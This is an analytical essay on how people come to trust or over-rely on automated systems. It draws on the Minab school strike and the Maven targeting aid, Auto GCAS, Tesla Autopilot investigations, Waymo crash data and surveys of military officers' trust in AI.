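On the first morning of the campaign, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that the strike killed at least 156 people, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Other counts are higher, including at least 175 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

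The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Workers had also removed the watchtowers, opened public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target when Central Command received them. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because their computer systems did not share it.

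The outdated label is the best-supported part of the explanation. It also fits the finding of a United Nations fact-finding mission that US forces aimed at the school building and did not hit it by accident while attacking the base, as reported by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. Planners can deliberately target a building while being wrong about what it is. Such a mistake does not excuse them, and the mission concluded that US forces had acted recklessly and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

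AI's role is much less certain. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled and checked the target list. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reported that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision.

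A later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to the software. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

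These accounts can all be true. Analysts could have left a wrong label in the database, Maven could have turned the label into a recommendation, and reviewers could have approved it. The reviewers may have trusted Maven too much, or they may have trusted the database, in which case they would have approved the same strike if a person had given them the entry. To tell which, investigators would need to know whether the reviewers checked Maven's recommendations less carefully than targets proposed by colleagues. None of the published accounts includes that comparison.

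The Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike might help. The military opened a formal investigation in March (Michigan Public, 2026), and members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 23 October. That day, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person who makes the final decision can still rely too much on the machine.

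The same point came up at a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026, announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. Their warning identifies a real gap, because official assurances that a person approves every strike leave out what that person checks. But nobody on the witness list represented Central Command, whose staff know how reviewers treated Maven's recommendations.

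### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta is mainly a shared digital map that combines drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports to show units where enemy forces are. Software can also pick out vehicles in the video. A soldier can compare a mark on the map with live footage, which makes some wrong labels easier to catch than an outdated entry in a database. The Ukrainian drone makers interviewed by Military Times said they always left the final decision to strike to a human operator.

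Ukrainian units also get more feedback than most. Drones often film their own attacks, and units submit the footage to earn points that they can exchange for equipment. The video may confirm that a drone hit a lorry, though it may not show who was inside. The points give units a reason to record successful attacks, but not to find out whether the targets they rejected were genuine.

### A system whose successes pilots can see

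The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, gives its users far better evidence. It compares an F-16 fighter's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to fly into the ground and the pilot does not react in time, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and hands back control. Pilots can override the manoeuvre or switch the system off.

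The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014. A team including Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, and Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory surveyed and interviewed pilots over several years to track their attitudes toward the system. Pilots had some reason to be suspicious, because earlier warning systems had raised false alarms and an unwanted climb could be dangerous in combat. The researchers found that trust depended heavily on whether the system interfered when it shouldn't, and that pilots trusted it more after hearing it had saved others.

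In 2016 the Air Force released a cockpit recording of one of these rescues. A student pilot had lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona and was diving towards the desert while an instructor shouted at him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. The system has since been credited with saving more than ten pilots.

Such a recording comes close to proving that the system saved the pilot's life, because investigators can use the aircraft's speed and direction and the position of the ground to calculate when it would have crashed. The pilot can also tell the rest of the squadron what happened.

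The design also avoids most disagreements. Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would already have pulled up. By the time it acts, the pilot has usually blacked out or become disoriented and is in no state to judge whether it is right. Terrain is also fixed, while enemy targets can be disguised or moved during the fighting. An air force that wanted pilots to trust a targeting aid as much as Auto GCAS would not have these advantages.

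### Why targeting aids give so little feedback

There is no set of correct answers against which to check a targeting aid's recommendations. After an attack, the evidence may lie under rubble in territory the attacker does not control. Survivors may have fled, and both sides have reasons to misreport who died.

Klare describes how Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. But a report that a building has collapsed does not show whether it was a legitimate target. The Minab strike would count as a success if judged only by whether the missiles destroyed the building they were aimed at.

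The public learned about Minab because the victims included more than a hundred children and anyone could examine satellite images of their school. If the missiles had killed three men in an ordinary house, the attackers might have recorded them as fighters and nobody might have investigated. Even in this case, the Associated Press (2026) reports that the US military had published no final account more than 120 days after the strike, although it had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school.

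Secrecy can also keep an inquiry's findings from the people who use these aids. The analyst who approved a target may lack permission to read the findings, or may have moved to another post before the inquiry ends. Senior officials and lawyers then learn the lesson, but the analyst whose trust in the aid should change does not.

Officers who overrule the machine get even less evidence about whether they were right than those who follow it. Suppose a system recommends bombing a house, and an analyst rejects the recommendation because the man inside seems to be a teacher. If the analyst is right, the targeting staff never find out, but if the man later takes part in an attack, someone may ask why he was still alive. The visible results of overruling the system will therefore tend to be bad, even if most overrides are correct. With Auto GCAS, the visible results tend to be good, because pilots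 hear about the crashes it prevented.

### How organizations produce reliance

People may also follow a machine because their organization leaves them little choice. The Israeli officers who spoke to +972 described an order to accept Lavender's lists and constant pressure from their superiors to supply more targets. One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. An army that wants all the names processed within weeks therefore limits how carefully its officers can check each one, unless it adds many reviewers.

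Cutting the number of reviewers also reduces the time available for each target. Suppose 20 people each have 10 hours to review 100 proposed targets, which allows two hours per target. If software raises the number of targets to 1,000, the time falls to 12 minutes. If half of the reviewers then lose their jobs, it falls to 6 minutes. All of this could happen without anyone's opinion of the software changing.

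Procedures can also encourage approval. If approving a target takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation, a tired officer will approve more doubtful ones. Staff who see colleagues denied promotion for slowing the process down will learn that their commanders expect speed. Training can have the same effect, as it did with the Patriot crews of 2003.

Organizational pressure may also help explain why officers could behave differently in war than in experiments. The Israeli personnel who were warier of strikes based on AI intelligence than of those based on human intelligence had no quota to meet. An officer can rely on a recommendation without trusting it, by approving it despite doubts.

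### Does fast approval prove automation bias?

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds does little checking in that time. Automation bias is one possible reason, but the officer may also be obeying an order or giving final approval to a file that analysts spent days preparing.

Commanders may also have knowingly accepted the risk. If they believed that 90 percent of Lavender's names were correct and decided to attack on that basis, their trust matched the only accuracy figure they had. On this view, their mistake was giving too little weight to killing the wrong people. More accurate beliefs about the software would not have changed their decision, so training people to recognize automation bias would not help. The decision may still have violated international law, whatever its psychological cause.

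Armed forces could tell these explanations apart from records that their computer systems probably already hold or could easily collect.

| Record | Pattern that suggests automation bias | Pattern that suggests another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Officers approve wrong recommendations as readily as right ones, despite having evidence against them | Officers reject most of the wrong ones |
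| Time per decision | Officers spend less time on AI proposals than on equally difficult proposals from colleagues | Officers hurry over both, which points to workload or orders |
| Earlier checks | Nobody examined the evidence because everyone assumed the software had | Analysts examined it before the final approval |
| Written orders | Officers skipped checks that the rules required and that they had time to make | The rules told them to skip the checks |
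| Later verification | Errors are much more common than officers believed | Errors are about as common as commanders had expected and accepted |

An override rate, like a switching rate, is hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations were right. If two units each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each rejects 50, one may have caught 40 of the mistakes and the other only 3, about as many as random rejection would catch.

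The same caution applies to figures that officials volunteer. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its AI had produced 100 targets a day and that forces had attacked half of them. Officers may have rejected the other half, which would be strong evidence against blind trust, but it is equally possible that the air force ran short of aircraft or that the targets moved.

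Variation in the time officers take per decision helps show whether they are examining the evidence. If they are, they should take longer over an unclear image than a clear one, and longer over a house than an isolated rocket launcher. If every approval takes about 20 seconds regardless of the target, either the officers are not examining the evidence or someone else has already examined it, which would appear in the log of earlier checks.

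Verification records would take the most work to collect, but a force would not have to investigate every strike. Suppose it chose 200 of the 13,000 targets in Iran at random and found that 10 had been mistakes. The estimated error rate would be about 5 percent, give or take 3 percentage points, which means roughly 260 to 1,040 mistaken strikes. The sample would have to be random because inquiries prompted by public outcry uncover mistaken strikes on schools far more often than strikes on misidentified men. Investigators would also need to follow up some of the recommendations that officers rejected, so that they could count the times people trusted the machine too little as well as too much.

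## What use on public roads shows about trust in automated driving

Road crashes leave a much better public record than air strikes. In the United States, carmakers and robotaxi companies must report many crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA can also demand vehicle data and press for a recall.

Driver assistance and driverless cars need separate treatment because drivers have to supervise assistance, while trusting a driverless car means being willing to ride in it, share the road with it and allow it to operate.

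### How attention changes with use

In naturalistic studies, researchers fit cars with cameras and data recorders and let people drive as they normally would. In one published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 20 volunteers for about a month each. Some had a car that could both steer and control its speed. These drivers were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

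In 2024 IIHS reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and triggered 3,858 reminders to pay attention. As the weeks passed, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each reminder ended. They had learned how to meet the system's attention checks, but not necessarily how to supervise its driving.

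Both samples were small, and the volunteers knew about the cameras, so other drivers may be less attentive. A month is also too short to show how attentive drivers are after a year.

Even a driver who knows about a particular fault may stop watching for it. In March 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a concrete barrier at about 70 miles per hour, killing the driver. He had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier before. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a phone game had probably distracted him.

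### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 that fit one of three patterns (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road, and in 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autopilot's steering by accident.

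NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives how long the hazard had been visible in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could work this out. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

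NHTSA concluded that these drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving, although they had met Tesla's requirements for showing attention. Records of braking and steering cannot show why a driver did nothing. Someone looking at a phone leaves the same record as someone who sees a parked lorry and expects the car to stop, as some drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track study seem to have done. A warning to look at the road helps only the driver who is looking at the phone.

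The investigators also blamed the design. They compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and found it unusual in combining weak checks on the driver with so much control over the car. They thought the name might lead people to trust it too much, whereas other companies used words like "assist". They identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part.

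None of this shows what share of Autopilot users are inattentive, because the data leave out inattentive drivers whose cars braked in time. NHTSA also could not establish a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Of the 489 crashes outside the three patterns, 75 involved a more advanced Tesla system. Investigators set aside most of the rest because they lacked data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully in use.

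### Overriding the car by accident

Autopilot's design allowed drivers to override it without realizing they had. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA examined 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override.

Other manufacturers' systems let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched its steering off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. Anyone counting overrides from vehicle logs would also have to separate accidental ones from real disagreements, since both begin with a driver turning the wheel.

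Even drivers who deliberately override the automation may not have been watching the road closely beforehand. In 2021 MIT researchers published an analysis of 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched Autopilot off themselves. The drivers looked at the road less before taking over than afterwards.

### The recall and the open investigations

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot to make its warnings more effective and reduce confusion about whether automated steering was on. By January 2026, 2,007,492 had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is almost 99 percent, an excellent rate for a recall, but it does not measure whether drivers are attentive.

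Within months, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, after 20 crashes in cars that had the update (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so those who most disliked the reminders could avoid some of the changes. The 20 crashes do not show that the update failed, because it may have prevented many others.

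Much of NHTSA's attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more advanced Tesla system that also drives on city streets but still requires a driver to supervise. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded a separate investigation into whether FSD can detect that poor visibility has impaired it and warn the driver in time. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of cars covered by that investigation at about 3.2 million and notes that a recall typically follows such an upgrade. On 2 July the agency requested more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026).

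The visibility investigation concerns drivers' trust that the car will warn them when it reaches its limits, which they can hardly check. A driver who relies on such warnings will assume that all is well when none comes. If sun glare blinds the cameras and the car gives no warning, even a driver who would have responded to one at once may make an error of omission.

Outsiders can learn little from the most serious recent cases because parts of the federal records are blacked out. This is true of the crashes described in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) and of a Missouri crash described in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026). In the Missouri case, Tesla's filing confirms that driver assistance was on, but that alone does not show whether it caused the crash or whether the driver could have prevented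 it.

### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes involving these cars, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published figures.

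| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and it gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. The weighting matters because human drivers' injury-crash rate is more than three times as high on Waymo's San Francisco routes as on its Phoenix routes.

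Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which airbags deploy. It also cannot adjust for the time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous.

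The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting. That makes it the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would make its streets safer. A careful, sober driver deciding whether to ride in one needs a comparison with other careful, sober drivers, and nobody has reliable mileage figures for them.

These weaknesses are too small to explain the gap in serious crashes. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, human drivers would have had 29 serious crashes to Waymo's 3.

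IIHS's independent study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers counted only the 64 driverless crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Since people fail to report about half of their crashes, the 68 percent may well be an underestimate.

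The results varied by city. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the self-driving cars in the study ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. This suggests that much of the remaining risk comes from other people's driving.

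### School buses, closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's cars have also made mistakes that few human drivers would. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and said it had already updated every affected car. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened afterwards.

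There was also trouble on freeways that month. Three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway trips in all five of the operating areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

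Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one concerned 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, none causing a collision or injury. For now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, and on 30 November Waymo was still working on a fix.

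The impressive crash figures don't cover these freeway failures, because Waymo's comparison includes only surface streets. Crash figures also leave out cases where a car passes a school bus and happens not to hit anyone.

Waymo's service kept growing despite earlier bad publicity from the school bus recall and from an incident in which one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Its total mileage rose from just over 220 million miles in March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 271.3 million in June. Mileage is an imperfect measure of riders' trust because it also depends on how many cars the company puts on the road. The figures also end too early to show whether the freeway ban discouraged people from riding.

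Regulators can act much faster than public habits change. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted sending NHTSA a false report, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

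### When a person advises the car

In most of the systems described so far, a machine advises and a person decides. Remote assistance reverses these roles. When a Waymo car meets a situation its software cannot resolve, such as a partly blocked street, it sends a question to a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera images and answers the question or suggests a path. The worker does not drive the car, and the software can reject the suggestion.

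Companies publish little about how often their automated cars receive remote help. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received it 2 to 4 percent of the time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If each worker helps one car at a time, at most about 2 percent of the fleet can receive help at once.

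Remote workers who advise automated cars can be wrong. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. This is an error of commission with the roles reversed, because the car had stopped correctly and then followed a person's wrong advice.

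An automated car may also request human help too often. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the dark junctions as four-way stops, but many sent a request for confirmation first. The requests arrived faster than workers could answer them, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Requesting confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car at a broken light, but it can fail when hundreds of cars do it at once.

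A more dangerous failure occurs when the car needs help but does not request it. Remote assistance, like the best arrangement in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, works only if the software has low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong. A car whose software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence will not request help.

Companies could score the software's use of advice with the same ratios that researchers use for people. Their logs should record what the car was going to do before it received advice, what the worker said and what the car did next. None of the leading companies publishes these ratios.

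### What roads offer that war does not

Miles of city driving are similar enough for analysts to compare crashes per million miles. The people involved in a crash usually know about it at once, and the police, insurers and often a camera record it. Human drivers do the same job on the same streets, so their crash rate is a baseline for judging automated driving.

Targeting has no equivalent, because armed forces do not publish how often their analysts choose the wrong target without AI. Even a reliable error rate for an AI-assisted process would therefore have no baseline for comparison. Suppose unaided staff were wrong in 5 percent of strikes and AI halved this to 2.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, investigators would need to verify about 900 strikes of each kind, and the two groups would have to be similar in difficulty. Driving data accumulate much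 faster, since Waymo's fleet covers a million miles in less than two days.

Road data can also show that people should trust an automated system more for some functions than for others. Analysts can examine pedestrian crashes separately from rear-end collisions, and Phoenix separately from San Francisco, and still have enough data on each to learn from. By contrast, a commander who wanted to know how a targeting aid performs on pickup trucks at dusk would probably have only a handful of confirmed cases.

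### Where road data mislead

Crash rates can be compared only when companies count crashes the same way. Until a rule change in 2025, a driverless car scraping its underside on a car park ramp could count as a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) judged only 22 percent of the 736 crashes it examined to be serious enough for a typical person to report. Companies also do not have to disclose their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

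Because drivers choose when to use assistance, it can look safer than it is. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on city streets, whether or not assistance is on. If 90 percent of assisted miles and 40 percent of other miles are on motorways, the average rate will be 1.3 crashes per million miles with assistance and 2.8 without. Assistance will seem to cut the crash rate by more than half, even though it has no effect. Owners who pay for the latest technology may also have newer cars or drive more carefully.

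Robotaxi passengers are also self-selected, since people who dislike the idea do not ride. High passenger ratings are therefore weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Pedestrians and cyclists cannot choose whether to encounter the cars, and company data contain very little about these groups' trust.

Rare events are the hardest to judge from Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles. If a particular kind of disaster has never happened in that distance, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 90 million miles. Americans die on the roads at a rate of just over one per 100 million miles. At that rate, only about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's mileage, too few for a firm conclusion about fatal crashes alone.

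Software can also repeat the same mistake across a fleet, as it may have done when three cars entered one construction closure. A city's human drivers make different mistakes, rarely all on the same day. So even if the average rate is low, a bad update or an unusual emergency could still affect thousands of cars at once.

### Why a safe car may still be distrusted

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the IIHS result a key milestone for earning public trust. The result may help, but most people will never experience the safety record directly. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had 55 more serious crashes over the same distance, yet nobody can identify the people who escaped injury. By contrast, the fighter pilots who came to trust Auto GCAS could meet a colleague it had saved.

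Failures are visible, and their number rises as the fleet grows. At Waymo's present crash rate, driving 4 million miles a week results in about 3 injury crashes, and driving 20 million would result in about 13. Human drivers would have about 75 over the same 20 million miles, but a person following the news would see four or five times as many stories about robotaxi crashes as before and might conclude that the cars were getting worse.

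The type of mistake also affects trust. People find it easy to stop for a police officer's raised hand, so a car that fails to do so looks incompetent, even though it avoids most of the crashes that people cause. The parenting chatbot in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment similarly looked incompetent.

Some distrust has little to do with the driving. Cruise lost its permits over its lack of honesty as well as its car's behaviour. Because Tesla blacks out parts of its filings, the public has reason to wonder about crashes that might prove to be the driver's fault. A safety record is evidence of what Lee and See call performance, but it cannot reassure someone who doubts the company's openness or who never agreed to share a street with its cars.

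It can also be reasonable to trust automated cars in some situations and distrust them in others. Waymo's record is strong on city streets but poor in closed freeway lanes, and how its cars behave around school buses is still under investigation. California's regulator made a similar distinction in November when it took the cars off the freeways but let them keep carrying passengers in the cities.

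## What officers and the public say about trusting AI

Most people have never used a targeting aid or ridden in a driverless car, so researchers often describe a system to them and ask whether they would trust it. The answers show which features people care about, but are less reliable for predicting what people would do.

### How officers rated imaginary systems

Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) is the most detailed study of officers. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, now a professor at the US Army War College, surveyed students there and at the Naval War College. The US military will draw its generals and admirals from the officers these colleges educate. His earlier article on the same experiment, *Trust but verify* (2024), reports a sample of nearly 100 officers, who gave more than 800 ratings. This was a convenience sample and does not represent the whole US military.

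Lushenko used a conjoint design, a method market researchers use to learn which product features matter to buyers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions covered nine features, such as the system's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed, and a computer picked the version of each at random. After each description, the officer rated the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

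Because the combinations are random, descriptions with high precision have on average the same mix of other features as descriptions with low precision. The difference between their average ratings therefore estimates the effect of precision alone. Systems with "maximum" precision averaged 0.70 and those with "moderate" precision, the lowest level, averaged 0.59:

$$0.70 - 0.59 = 0.11$$

One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, so maximum precision added a little under half a step. The table shows the main effects.

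| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Human control | Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Civilian casualties | The highest number instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
| Soldiers saved | The smallest increase above 0 to 2 | +0.04 (not significant) |
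| Mission | A high contribution instead of a medium one | +0.05 |
| Oversight | International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect on trust. If the effects add up, trust is 0.29 higher for a system with maximum precision, shared control and international regulation than for one with moderate precision, full autonomy and no regulation. That gain is slightly smaller than the loss when civilian casualties go from the lowest number to the highest. Saving soldiers clearly raised trust only when the number saved reached about 200. Some officers weighed civilian casualties against soldiers saved, and one accepted civilian casualties if the system saved "at least as many U.S. soldiers".

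The officers trusted systems that shared control with a person more than manually operated ones. They were especially wary of fully autonomous strikes. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

Systems under US regulation averaged 0.66 and those under international regulation 0.67, although Lushenko emphasizes the effect of international regulation. The officers apparently wanted the technology regulated but cared little who regulated it. Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology also made no difference.

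The officers mildly trusted most of what they read about, though their trust was easy to lose. Lushenko describes them as sceptical of AI, but the averages he reports for individual features are mostly between 0.58 and 0.70, where 0.5 is the point between trust and distrust. The average fell below 0.5, to 0.47, only for systems that caused the most civilian casualties.

### Judging a result that is already known

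Trust matters when the outcome is uncertain, but Lushenko told the officers how many civilians the system had killed and how many soldiers it had saved before they rated it. An officer who gives a low rating to a system that has killed hundreds of civilians may be condemning the result rather than predicting how the system will behave next time. The effect of civilian casualties may therefore reflect approval more than trust. The effects of precision and human control are better evidence about trust, because those features bear on what the system might do in future.

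The paper presents its results as evidence on strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read about army forces using a new technology in a war that had already begun, and the 2024 article describes the same experiment as a study of trust on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers weigh similar considerations at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who doubt this repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. An officer could easily want different things from software that spots tanks than from software that advises on ending a war.

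### Cadets and officers in other countries

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the same survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission.

The cadets' age or their inexperience may explain this. Many of the senior officers had been to war, and some had made decisions about drone strikes, so they had more reason to think about the consequences of a false identification. Researchers cannot separate the two explanations with a single survey, but they could by following the same cadets through their careers.

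Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow also wrote about this group in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which questions the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. In their podcast with Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko says their research found that cadets can be trained to trust AI that directs soldiers in battle. Sparrow warns against deferring to people who grew up with digital technology, because familiarity can make them less critical of it. If Sparrow is right, the cadets' greater trust doesn't show that the senior officers are too cautious.

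Finnish officers set conditions much like the Americans'. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025 and asked whether they could "directly rely" on a picture of the battlefield generated by AI. Many said they could, but only if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand.

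The Finnish answers to another question changed markedly in autumn 2025, when most respondents thought the military should use AI as widely as possible because limits would give the adversary an advantage. This may reflect a real change of mood, but each year's course has different students. The researchers also told respondents to assume that the law allowed each use and that other NATO members had approved something similar, so the answers cannot show whether Finnish officers care about regulation as much as the Americans do.

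Lushenko cites Miron, Sattler and colleagues' *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (2025) as evidence that senior British officers judge AI by similar standards, but nobody in that study rated their trust in an AI system. The study is about human augmentation, meaning technology that raises a person's physical or mental abilities above the normal range. It combined nine focus groups with a survey of 43 serving personnel, who rated ethical principles such as informed consent, accountability and respect for international law. Some of these principles overlap with the American officers' conditions.

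British evidence specifically about AI comes from the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), which draws on interviews with defence practitioners and legal experts. It identifies legal accountability and the limits of the technology among the main difficulties in bringing AI into battlefield command. Such interviews can uncover concerns a questionnaire would miss, but they can't measure how many officers share them.

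### Supporting a technology without trusting it

The Finnish officers who wanted wider use of AI did not necessarily trust it more. In 2023 Sarah Kreps, Lushenko and two colleagues described a similar "trust paradox" among the American public, whose willingness to see AI used could exceed their trust in it. They asked people about AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation, and the gap was clearest for police surveillance. People's reasons included a fear of missing out, hope that later versions would be more trustworthy, and a belief that the benefits outweighed the risks.

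Lushenko then looked for the same gap among officers in a separate experiment at the two war colleges, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). Officers read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A comparison group read a description without those details. All rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

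Trust in AI that made strategic decisions was 18.8 percent below the comparison group's when machines oversaw the decisions and 10.5 percent below when humans did. Of the four kinds of AI, the officers most supported the one that made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

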